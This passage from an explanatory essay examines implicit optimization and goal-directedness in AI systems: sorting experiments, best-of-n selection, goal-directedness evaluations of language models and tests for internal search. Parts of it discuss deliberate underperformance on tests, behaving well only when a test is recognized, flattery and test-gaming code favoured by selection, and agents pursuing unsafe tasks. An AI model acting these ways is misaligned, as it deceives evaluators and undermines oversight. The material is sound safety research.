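| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 19% |

Differences in speed probably cause the clustering. Selection sort needed about 1,100 swaps on average, while bubble and insertion sort needed about 2,450 to 2,480. Fast cells reach roughly the right place first and sit together until the slow ones arrive. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea with an array that held ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, so that clusters could survive in a fully sorted array. In the two mixtures that included selection sort, clustering lasted to the end. In the mixture of bubble and insertion sort, which are about equally fast, it peaked early. They accepted that speed differences could explain the clustering.

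They also described the clustering as aiming for a particular value, such as 0.69. The evidence doesn't support that, because any process that stops has to stop at some value. A better test would be to wait until clusters have formed, swap cells that hold equal numbers but have different types, and see whether the clusters return. The bubble and insertion rules wouldn't bring them back, since cells following those rules never swap with a cell of equal value. The sorted order, by contrast, does recover after being disturbed.

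The podcaster Brett Hall criticized the work in *Reaction to Michael Levin Part 3* (2026). A forum user persuaded by the critique, vladiim, argues in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?* that once each number follows its own rule, researchers are studying a population of simple agents rather than the original algorithm. Vladiim adds that the Game of Life showed decades ago that such agents produce unexpected patterns. This is a fair objection to calling the clustering a hidden property of familiar algorithms, but it does not explain the delayed gratification, which the traditional algorithms also showed.

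In a further experiment, one type of cell sorted upwards and the other downwards, and the arrays settled at 42.5%, 73.7% or 38.3% sorted, depending on the mixture. This result is more relevant to implicit optimization than the earlier ones because it shows that conflicting fixed rules can bring a system to a state that none of them specifies.

### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that one could measure optimization by how small a target a system hits. The observer ranks all possible outcomes by how well they satisfy the supposed preferences, and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the actual one. The optimization power is then

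−log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good)

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of possibilities represents 10 bits. The thermostat's success in one reading represents 1 bit, or 0.69 nats.

Bubble sort scores far higher. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to arrange 100 different numbers, and only one is in ascending order, so sorting them takes about 525 bits of optimization. The cells do this without comparing complete arrangements. The measure therefore doesn't show whether a system searches, and a bottle cap can also score well on it. The score also depends on how the observer ranks arrangements. An array in descending order is as rare as one in ascending order, but it scores zero if the observer ranks arrangements by how many pairs are in ascending order.

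A single random choice can score at least 1 bit by luck, since it has a 50% chance of landing in the best half of the outcomes. To separate luck from optimization, the observer has to repeat the trial and compare the results with a baseline.

### Choosing the best of *n* outputs

A language model trained by imitation produces each kind of reply about as often as similar text appeared in its training data. A scoring program only rates replies it is given. Best-of-*n* sampling combines the two by drawing *n* replies from the model and keeping the one with the highest score. The combined system searches, even if neither part does so alone, because it generates candidates, evaluates them and picks one.

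Suppose 5% of a model's replies flatter the user, and the scorer rates these above all others. The combined system flatters the user whenever at least one of the *n* drafts does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Drafts (*n*) | Chance that the chosen reply flatters the user | Bound on divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 56% | 1.84 |
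| 64 | 96% | 3.17 |

The last column shows how far selection can move the system from the model it started with. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log of the ratio between an output's new probability and its old one. Consider a reply that scores higher than a fraction *F* of the model's replies. Any of the *n* drafts could be this reply, and it wins if the other *n* − 1 all score lower. Selection therefore multiplies its probability by *n* × *F*ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the log of this factor over the chosen replies gives

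log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The formula is exact if no two replies tie and is an upper bound otherwise. In the flattery example, a scorer that only distinguishes flattering replies from the rest produces many ties, so the actual divergence is 1.01 nats.

The original model is a better baseline here than the uniform random choice used in MEG. Almost all random strings of words are nonsense, so any fluent model would look highly goal-directed by comparison. Divergence from the original model measures only what the selection added.

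Since *F* is at most 1, best-of-16 sampling can make a reply at most 16 times as likely, so a reply that the model would give once in a billion attempts remains very rare. The selection pressure is strongest on outputs that are uncommon but within the model's normal range.

People can create this pressure without thinking of it as optimization. Suppose a programmer reruns a code-writing model until a draft passes some tests. If 2% of drafts solve the problem and another 1% pass only because they contain the expected answers, a third of the accepted programs will not solve the problem. The model has not changed, and the tests do not score these programs higher than real solutions. Users who repost only the most striking outputs apply a similar filter, as do recommender systems that promote what people click on.

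### Demons in imperfect search

In these examples the chosen outputs exploit a weakness in the scorer. A search that runs for many rounds can also have a weakness in how it carries candidates from one round to the next. It may then favour candidates that exploit this weakness, even if they are worse by the standard the search is meant to apply. John Wentworth called such candidates "demons in imperfect search" in a 2020 post.

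A hypothetical program evolves maze-solving routines. It tests 1,000 routines on 100 mazes, then fills the next round with copies of each routine in proportion to the number of mazes it solves. Because of a bug, routines that finish early get 20% more copies. Ordinary routines solve 80 mazes. One mutant gives up quickly on hard mazes and solves only 72, but the bonus raises its effective score to 72 × 1.2 = 86.4.

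The ratio of quitters to ordinary routines therefore grows by a factor of 86.4/80 = 1.08 per round. Starting from one in 1,000, quitters make up half the population after 90 rounds and 99% after 150. By then the average routine solves about 8 fewer mazes than at the start. The search reliably produces this result, though it was not designed to, and each quitter is only a fixed rule for giving up.

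In this model, a worse candidate spreads if *q* × *f* > 1, where *q* is its quality relative to the others and *f* is the bonus factor it gets from the flaw. Stronger selection for quality can reverse the outcome. If the program gave out copies in proportion to the square of the number of mazes solved, the product would be 0.9² × 1.2 = 0.97, and the quitters would slowly die out.

Once quitters have taken over, further rounds of search can improve the exploit as well as maze-solving ability. For example, a new variant that solves 72 mazes but finishes early enough for a 30% bonus would displace the old one. The toy model shows that selection alone can produce and refine the exploit, so a "demon" need not plan to manipulate the search, although the word suggests that it does.

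A real case from biology is the t haplotype, a stretch of DNA that some house mice carry. A male with one copy passes it to more than 90% of his offspring, instead of the usual half, because it disables sperm that lack it. Embryos with two copies often die, and the males that survive are sterile. The haplotype persists because it interferes with how reproduction samples genes.

Such exploits need feedback from one round to the next. A single round of best-of-*n* sampling from a fixed model has no such feedback, because the winning reply doesn't affect how the model produces the others. Training the model on its winning replies and sampling again creates it. In the maze program, an investigator could look for an exploit by removing the early-finish bonus and continuing the search. If quitters made up half the population, they would fall to about 0.5% within 50 rounds, whereas routines that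 had spread because they solved more mazes would stay common.

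## How goal-directed are language models in tests?

Researchers usually test a language model for goal-directedness by giving it a goal in the prompt and recording what it does. A model that fails may not have been pursuing the goal, or may have been unable to reach it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have measured a model's abilities one at a time, checked whether its mistakes are consistent, and compared its moves with the information in its activations.

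### Do models use the abilities they have?

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. Unlike MEG, their score does not fall just because a model lacks skill. It is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of random choices, and *R*\* is the average result the model would get by making full use of its measured abilities.

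Suppose a model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can from blocks of 6, 8 and 10 cm, and can learn their heights only through noisy measurements. Choosing at random gives an average of 16 cm, and the best pair gives 18 cm. When the model is asked only to measure the blocks, its estimates are accurate enough that picking the two that seem tallest would give 17.5 cm on average. If its towers actually average 17.2 cm, its score is (17.2 − 16)/(17.5 − 16) = 0.8. A model whose less accurate estimates would give only 17 cm on average would score 1 if its towers averaged 17 cm.

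Everitt and colleagues used three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. Each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the model could measure a block repeatedly. Measuring a 9 cm block and a 10 cm block once each would put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time, while averaging nine measurements of each would reduce this to about 1%. In a second task, the model was given the heights and had to design two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build these towers step by step, while the environment sometimes replaced its actions with random ones or inserted passages from Wikipedia as distractions. In the last task, the model had to do all of this and measure the blocks itself. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers tested each ability separately and simulated the result of combining them.

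The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, all of which are now several generations old. Most of the models underused their abilities, especially in measuring. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. The longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its results stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

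Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities. *GDM paper*, a forum review, puts both above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%, and objects that this leaves little room to detect whether later models are more goal-directed. The score can also be too high, because it assumes that models do their best on the small tasks used to measure their abilities. A model that put equally little effort into everything could still score 1.

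### Persistence and restraint

Newer tests use longer tasks. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to complete a set number of items and used a separate program to check that the items were valid and distinct. In some settings, standard agents never finished. Adding software that tracked the remaining work raised the success rate to 25–50%, so poor record-keeping, rather than the lack of a goal, probably caused much of the failure.

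*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) follows up on experiments in which language models trading simulated stocks drifted away from their assigned goals. The drift seemed to come mainly from pattern-matching, a natural weakness for a model trained to continue text.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026) examines 946 plans that models wrote while playing the board game Risk. The final objective appeared in 58.5% of Gemini's plans, 3.1% of Claude's, 1.4% of Kimi's and 0.4% of GPT-5.1's. The average gain was 5.2 territories on turns whose plans mentioned the objective and 4.1 on other turns. But Gemini mentioned the objective more often when it was already winning, so the difference doesn't show that focusing on the objective helped. A model can also pursue an objective without writing it down.

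Other tests find too much goal pursuit. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measures how often agents that operate a computer keep pursuing a task regardless of whether it is feasible or safe. The average was 80.8%, and the lowest rates were 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 65.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The same habit could explain both this result and the seemingly opposite finding that models underuse their abilities. A model that starts immediately on whatever the prompt asks for will take too few measurements and fail to stop when the request is a bad idea.

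### Are a model's mistakes consistent?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned the common assumption that a superintelligent AI would pursue one goal consistently, pointing out that people are intelligent and often a "hot mess". Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

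error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For a coding task with one pass-or-fail test, let *p* be the share of attempts that pass. The error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is *p*.

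| Passes in 10 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When a model is scored on several tests, error-incoherence is roughly the chance that the model would pass a test it has failed on another attempt. A broken model that fails every time scores 0, the same as a model that consistently pursues the wrong goal.

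Hägele and colleagues collected at least about 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software bugs, and questions about safety. In every setting, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers consider this their most robust finding.

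Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer answers were about as accurate but had higher error-incoherence. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the trend may come from the questions. A long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one, which may justify only one or two. If so, any model's answers would vary more when its arguments were longer, and the trend would reveal little about the models.

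The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell slightly, though the trend was noisy. In the forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that the paper's summary did not make this clear.

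### Transformers that copy an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to copy a program that searches for the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl, which is much steeper in some directions than in others. At each step the program moves a fixed distance of 0.005 in the direction of steepest descent. The transformers learned to predict each next step from 20,000 recorded runs of the program, with positions and steps written as strings of digits. Each transformer then had to descend by itself for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

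Larger transformers finished closer to the lowest point. Their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The experiment supports this only weakly. The transformers always gave their most probable output, so the variance came only from differences between starting points. Even a perfect copy of the original program would have an error-incoherence close to 1. Its steps have a fixed length, so it keeps stepping over the lowest point, and its final positions scatter around that point with almost no bias. RobertM added that the bias of the smaller transformers reflected a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

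Hägele and colleagues compare this to training a mesa-optimizer. But a transformer could learn to map each position directly to the next step, without representing the bowl or comparing alternatives. It would then be an amortized policy, although applying its steps repeatedly would still produce an optimizing system in Flint's sense.

### Does inconsistency show that a model has no goal?

The researchers saw their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. RobertM replied that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1 but makes so few errors that it could be extremely effective. In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one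 of the researchers answered that this would still be reassuring, because any unintended goal would vary between copies of the model and over time.

Another commenter pointed out that acting randomly is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option with probability one third cannot be exploited, so a player's choices can vary even when the goal is fixed.

Suppose a model deliberately fails a test with four options per question, and a tester scores its errors by squared distance from the correct answer. If the model always picks the same wrong option, its error-incoherence is 0. If it picks randomly among the three wrong options, its error-incoherence is 1/3, although its goal is the same. An honest model that guesses among all four options has an error-incoherence of 1/2. The researcher argued in the comments that a deceptive model would make consistent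 errors because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. Here that outcome is the low mark, so a tester who looks only at the individual answers would partly miss the consistency.

Inconsistent errors can still be evidence against some hidden goals. A third commenter argued that a capable model with the wrong goal would usually keep choosing the action that best served that goal. For example, an agent trained in a video game learned to run consistently to the right instead of collecting a coin. This argument works only when some wrong answers serve the supposed goal better than others.

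*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes. Hägele and colleagues have since revised their account to clarify that they measured only the consistency of errors, not whether successful behaviour is coherent.

### Are optimizers too rare to expect?

Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect inconsistent behaviour. A language model is a dynamical system, meaning that a rule takes it from one state to the next as it produces text. Systems that optimize a fixed objective have measure zero among all dynamical systems, so the probability of picking one at random is zero. The researchers inferred that AI systems are unlikely to act as optimizers unless developers make a considerable effort to make them do so.

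RobertM's post includes a reply by Claude Opus 4.5, which notes that systems able to write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Language models can do both because training does not pick systems at random. The researcher agreed and said this was the point: developers have to work for every useful property, and the open question is whether training produces competent optimization before it produces the right objective. On this reading, training could produce optimizers despite their rarity, just as it produced systems that write grammatical English.

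The argument also depends on requiring a system to optimize its objective exactly. For example, a rule that repeatedly replaces a number *x* with *ax* + *b*, where *a* is between −1 and 1, brings the number towards *b*/(1 − *a*) from any starting point. The choices of *a* and *b* that make this limit exactly 3 have measure zero, but those that put it between 2.9 and 3.1 have positive measure. Implicit optimization requires only reliable pressure towards some set of outcomes, so the rarity of perfect optimizers is not a reason to think implicit optimization is rare.

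### Moves that make sense on the model's own map

Arghal and colleagues checked how many of GPT-OSS-20B's wrong moves in their grids would have been right on the maps their probes decoded. They took the most probable positions for the model and the goal, worked out the best moves on the decoded map, and compared them with the model's actual moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The model may have been heading for where its internal map put the goal.

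Some of these matches would happen by chance. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the model closer to the goal, so a map with random positions would make a given move look right up to half the time. In a maze with a single route, it would do so about a quarter of the time. The researchers found a match rate of 88.4% in grids with few walls, well above these levels, but only 37.4% in the most maze-like grids.

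The decoded map also contains errors made by the probe. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. The map explains some of the model's mistakes, but it isn't an exact record of the information the model was using.

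A mistaken map would not obviously explain why the model moved towards useless keys. In the grids with a key but no door, about 97% of its moves were optimal. Of its mistakes, 75% were moves towards the key, but these made up only about 2% of all its moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model moved towards keys because it had learned from text about games to associate them with progress. If so, this is a small example of implicit optimization, a consistent tendency towards an outcome that the prompt did not specify.

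As the model reasoned in writing, the accuracy of the map decoded from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate decoder's accuracy at reading the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. By the end of its reasoning, the model seems to encode its decision more clearly than the layout it was based on.

### Why changing one layer did not change the move

A probe can show that a model's activations contain a map, but not that the model uses it. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another. They made pairs of seven-by-seven grids that differed in the position of the model or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They used only pairs in which the model had moved correctly in both grids.

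Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once did change it when the patch was applied at the text of the grid or just before the answer. When the right move was the same in both grids, the patched model still made that move in all 144 runs, so patching did not simply disrupt the model.

This is probably because the model has the same information in many places. If researchers edit one layer at a word after the grid, the next layers can read the original grid again. If they edit one layer of the grid text, later words may already have copied information from the layers below. The model's written reasoning may also repeat the positions or the chosen direction.

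Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found this kind of rereading in a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. They gave it lists of two to four subtasks and examined its attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words to the current one. They could correctly describe the next subtask from the outputs of 122 heads more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it.

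Passing this information from one token to the next uses up a layer, so a transformer can carry it forward only a limited number of tokens. The subtask became readable only after layer 40 of 64, so the remaining layers could carry it across only 24 tokens, but the model often stayed on a subtask for well over 30 tokens. Sen Sharma and colleagues proposed that the model instead keeps rereading its instructions and comparing them with the code written so far.

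In one experiment, researchers changed what 250 attention heads read from the instructions while a language model was working. The model switched to the subtask in the substituted instructions about 94% of the time. Changing the heads' information about progress produced the predicted subtask 57% of the time, compared with 3% for randomly chosen heads. The model also had backup heads. Blocking the original 122 heads had little effect, but blocking 250 sharply reduced its success.

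If GPT-OSS-20B rereads the grid in a similar way, the next reading would undo an edit to a single layer. The coding result is good evidence that a model can represent an instructed goal and use it to choose its next action, but it is not evidence of internal search, because a model can work through a list of subtasks without generating and comparing alternatives.

### Hidden goals and recognized tests

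These tests mostly measure how well a model pursues a goal it was given, while implicit optimization concerns goals that nobody gave it. A model may follow instructions reliably yet pursue nothing without them, or follow them poorly because it is serving another goal. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to finish quickly and keep answers short, which would conflict with measuring blocks many times. Their score cannot separate the effect of such training from a lack of effort.

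Measuring error-incoherence has a similar limit, because calculating bias requires a known target. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts what they can measure about hidden objectives. The attraction to useless keys is closer to what an investigator would want to find, but Arghal and colleagues could detect it only because they had put keys in the grids.

Models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. This need not change their behaviour, but Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with a hidden goal might behave well in a test, or fail it deliberately, if that served the goal. Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the testers will see the harmful action in only 1% of runs. Running the same test more often would not bring their estimate closer to 10%.

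*GDM paper* suggests that an unexpectedly low goal-directedness score could be a warning that a model is underperforming on purpose. This would work if the model held back on the full task but not on the smaller ones that measure its abilities. If it held back on both, *R*\* would fall along with *R*, and the score could stay close to 1. Error-incoherence could also mislead testers. As RobertM pointed out, a deceptive model might behave well while they measured it, so they would see only its ordinary, inconsistent mistakes.

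## What evidence would show that a network searches internally?

Animal psychologists had to distinguish planning from stored responses long before anyone tried to do so in neural networks. A mouse may press a lever because it expects food or because pressing has become a habit, and the two look the same until something changes. In the classic tests, experimenters therefore change the value of an outcome, or how to reach it, and observe what the animal does before it can relearn.

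### Making a reward worthless

In an outcome devaluation test, an animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of food and a second lever for another. The experimenter then makes one flavour unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and returns the animal to the levers, which no longer deliver food. An animal that chooses by expected outcome should avoid the lever that used to give that flavour. An animal that presses out of habit should press both levers as before, because nothing has happened at the levers to weaken the habit.

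In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) tested 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some mice practised the final training schedule for two days and others for seven. The mice could drink as much as they liked of the flavour they had worked for before one test, and of the other flavour before another, so fullness alone could not explain a difference in pressing. The briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about as often in both tests. Inhibiting the dorsolateral striatum, a brain area involved in habits, made the overtrained mice sensitive to which flavour they had drunk. This suggests that a habit can mask an ability to pursue outcomes without removing it.

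Researchers can run the same test on a network by freezing its weights and changing an outcome's value through its input. But a lookup table would pass if it had an entry for not pressing the lever when full of chocolate. A mouse that has never pressed a lever while full of chocolate is unlikely to have stored such a response, but a network trained on billions of examples might have. The test is informative only if training did not cover the new values.

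### The two-step task

In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that changes the route to a reward instead of its value. In a simplified version, the subject chooses action A or B. Action A leads to state *a* 80% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and B does the reverse. The state then either gives a reward or doesn't, and which state is more likely to give one changes from time to time.

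A model-free learner stores a value for each action, and raises or lowers the value of the action it took according to the result. A model-based learner updates the value of the state where the trial ended, then uses a world model to work out what each action is worth:

value of A = 0.8 × value of *a* + 0.2 × value of *b*

The two probabilities are swapped for B. Suppose all values start at 0.5, a reward raises the updated value to 0.75, and no reward lowers it to 0.25. If the subject chooses A, lands in *b* and gets a reward, the model-based value of A is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55, and the value of B is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70.

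| Result of choosing A | Model-free values (A, B) | Next choice | Model-based values (A, B) | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State *a*, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.70, 0.55 | A |
| State *a*, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.30, 0.45 | B |
| State *b*, reward | 0.75, 0.50 | A | 0.55, 0.70 | B |
| State *b*, no reward | 0.25, 0.50 | B | 0.45, 0.30 | A |

The predictions differ only after the rare transition to *b*. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflected both kinds of learning.

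### A network that seems to plan

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from one step to the next, on many rounds of the two-step task. They used a model-free algorithm, then froze the network's weights. The network still adapted to each new round, and its choices followed the model-based pattern. The prediction errors implied by its internal estimates of future reward closely matched those of a model-based algorithm (*r*² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one. In an earlier version of the experiment, *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), performance fell to chance when the network no longer received information about its rewards.

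Behaviour that looks planned doesn't show that a network plans, because a training method that does no planning can produce it. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, built an agent that ends up with four stored responses: after a reward in state *a*, choose action A; after a reward in *b*, choose B; after no reward in *a*, choose B; after no reward in *b*, choose A. In these four cases the agent makes the same choices as a model-based planner, although it never works out where an action leads.

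An agent using the four-response strategy bases its choice only on the last trial. The network's choices also depended on earlier trials, as a model-based learner's do, so Wang and colleagues could rule out that strategy. They could not rule out another strategy that Akam and colleagues described, in which an agent estimates which state currently gives more reward and has one stored choice for each possibility. That agent gets about as much reward as a planner and behaves very similarly.

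The usual analysis can also make a model-free learner seem to take the transitions into account, as Akam and colleagues found in the simplified task. Such a learner tends to choose correctly when it already has a strong preference, and correct choices lead more often to rewards after common transitions. Its existing preference then looks like a response to the transition. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the previous choice was correct removed the false signal.

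One control is to occasionally swap the common and rare transitions, as in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*. After a swap, a fixed link from "reward in *b*" to "choose B" no longer works. But a network trained on many such swaps could learn to track both the better state and the current transitions, and store a choice for each of the four combinations.

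Wang and colleagues therefore tried a harder test, closer to devaluation. Their network had to collect rewards in a fixed environment of 32 states, with the rewards rearranged each round. There were about 1.4 billion possible arrangements, far more than the network saw in training. It received the arrangement as input and had five steps to process it before acting. On new arrangements it came close to the best possible score and beat a rule that took the shortest path to the largest reward. Its estimates of future reward also became more accurate during the five steps. These results make simple memorization unlikely and show that the network did useful computation before it moved, but they don't show that it compared routes.

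The same caution applies to language models. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 made model-based choices on a written version of the two-step task and attributes them to deliberate, model-based learning. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which assesses a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, argues that any system that performs the task must evaluate actions using the task's transition structure. The agent with four stored responses is a counterexample. A language model that merely copied people's choices would also show the same pattern, because those choices are partly model-based.

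### Four levels of internal evidence

Looking inside the network can help, but each kind of internal evidence also has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | Test | Possible false positive | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the future is present | Train a probe to read a later action or output | The information follows directly from the input | Train the same probe on the input alone and on an untrained network |
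| The information affects the output | Change it and see whether the output changes as predicted | The edit disturbs something else, or selects another stored plan | Make random edits of the same size, and use unfamiliar problems |
| The network compares candidates | Find several candidates and their values, then change the value of a rejected one | The values are stored, as in a model-free learner | Change a predicted consequence and see whether the values follow |
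| The target is replaceable | Overwrite the represented target and see whether all later behaviour serves the new one | A table or simple steering rule takes the target as an input | Use new targets that the network can reach only by detours |

A probe that can read a future state from a network's activations does not by itself show that the network planned ahead. Suppose a network reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and has to predict the next number. It needs only the last number and the step size. From these, a probe trained on many such sequences can work out the number two places ahead (10) or 100 places ahead (206), though the network did no planning. The probe should also be simple, because if the activations encode a map of a maze, a powerful probe could solve the maze itself.

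Even a probe for a property of the current state can mislead. NicholasKees and janus gave the example of probes that seemed to detect "king safety" in a chess network but might have been detecting something correlated with it, such as the number of pieces on the board.

Researchers can test for internal search by changing a network's representation of a future position and checking whether its next move changes. Suppose a network is moving a marker from (1,0) to the exit at (2,2) in the open three-by-three maze. A probe indicates that the marker will be at (2,1) after two moves, and the network is about to move right. Researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads (1,2) instead. If the network now moves up, information about a later position has affected the present move. If it still moves right, that information may have been a by-product that the network doesn't use to choose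 its move.

A network with two stored routes would pass this test, because the edit could replace "right, up, up" with "up, up, right". Precise edits are also difficult. NicholasKees and janus asked whether a network trained on addition could be made to treat 2 + 2 as 5 without losing its ability to add. Researchers therefore have to check that the edit leaves unrelated abilities intact and produces the change they predicted.

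One sign of internal search is that a network compares candidate options. Suppose it assigns 0.7 to the route it takes and 0.4 to a route it rejects. If it chooses by comparing these values, lowering the 0.4 to 0.1 should make no difference, but raising it to 0.8 should make the network switch routes. That result would be stronger evidence of search than finding a single plan inside the network, because it involves an option that doesn't appear in the network's normal behaviour.

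Finding a score for each option doesn't by itself show that a network searches. The model-free learner in the two-step task also has a value for each action and picks the higher one, and a language model gives a probability to every possible next token. To distinguish search from stored values, researchers could edit the network's internal map so that a wall blocks the step from (2,1) to (2,2). If the network searches, the route through (2,1) should lose value and the route through (1,2) should keep its value. If this also happens in layouts unlike those used in training, the network is probably evaluating routes by their consequences.

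**Replacing the target.** NicholasKees and janus argued that a general-purpose search procedure cannot have its target built in, because it has to work for many problems. Even a network trained for a single target might need a replaceable one if it breaks the problem into subproblems with their own targets. If the network searches this way, overwriting the exit square with (0,2) should send the marker there from any starting point, and the network should still avoid dead ends as well as before.

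Replacing a network's target shows which outcome its behaviour serves, which matters more for safety than whether it searches internally. It does not establish that the network compares candidates, because systems that compare no candidates can respond the same way. Turning the dial on a thermostat redirects everything it does, and so would changing the target given to a lookup table. Such a table would need 36,864 entries to cover every layout of the small maze with each of its nine squares as the exit.

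The target a network represents may still differ from the outcome people care about. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a mouse that learns to look for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. An investigator who found a representation of "yellow" in the mouse would also need to know which yellow things were around it.

### Can a classifier detect goals directly?

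Xu and Rivera used a classifier to distinguish sparsely from densely trained copies of Llama 2 7B. It identified the densely trained copies, which had learned from every token, with over 70% accuracy. It also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons between answers, as sparsely trained about 66% of the time.

Xu and Rivera took this last result as tentative evidence that the classifier generalizes, since the method gives one training signal per text. But a classifier that detected only the kind of training signal would give the same result. Their classifier learned to label how the researchers had trained a model, not whether the model pursued anything, and they acknowledged that it might be responding to features of the fine-tuning process.

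Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on policies for a small taxi game, then altered 70 to 80 actions in other policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings for goal-directedness stayed about the same. The classifiers seemed to be responding to something other than goal-directedness, such as how often a policy stayed in one place.

A better test would show whether a detector responds to goal-directed behaviour or to sparse training. Researchers could give one model a dense training signal by having it copy every move of a skilled planner. They could give another a sparse signal by rewarding it only at the end of each text for reciting a fixed phrase. A detector of goal-directedness should rate the first model higher, while a detector of sparse training would rate the second higher.

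### Why a failed search proves little

NicholasKees and janus pointed out that experiments often test a narrower hypothesis than the one researchers care about. For example, a probe might test whether a network represents complete candidate moves in a form that a simple classifier can read. If the result is negative, the network might still represent candidates in another form. Expert chess players remember familiar groups of pieces as single units, and a network might likewise compress its candidates. Greater compression would make them look more like noise to an outside observer.

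Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a network searches, and tests it with a tool that detects search in 30% of the networks that do it and gives no false alarms. After a negative result, the chance is still 41% (0.35/(0.35 + 0.5)). With a tool that detects 95% of cases, it would fall to about 5%. Nobody knows the detection rate when a large network has learned to search by itself.

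Search may also offer the network no advantage on the task. In simulations of the original two-step task, Akam and colleagues found that the best model-based learner won a reward on 55.7% of trials and the best model-free learner on 55.8%. In the simplified task, the figures were 64.9% and 59.4%. A negative result on the original version would therefore be weak evidence about what a network does when planning increases reward.

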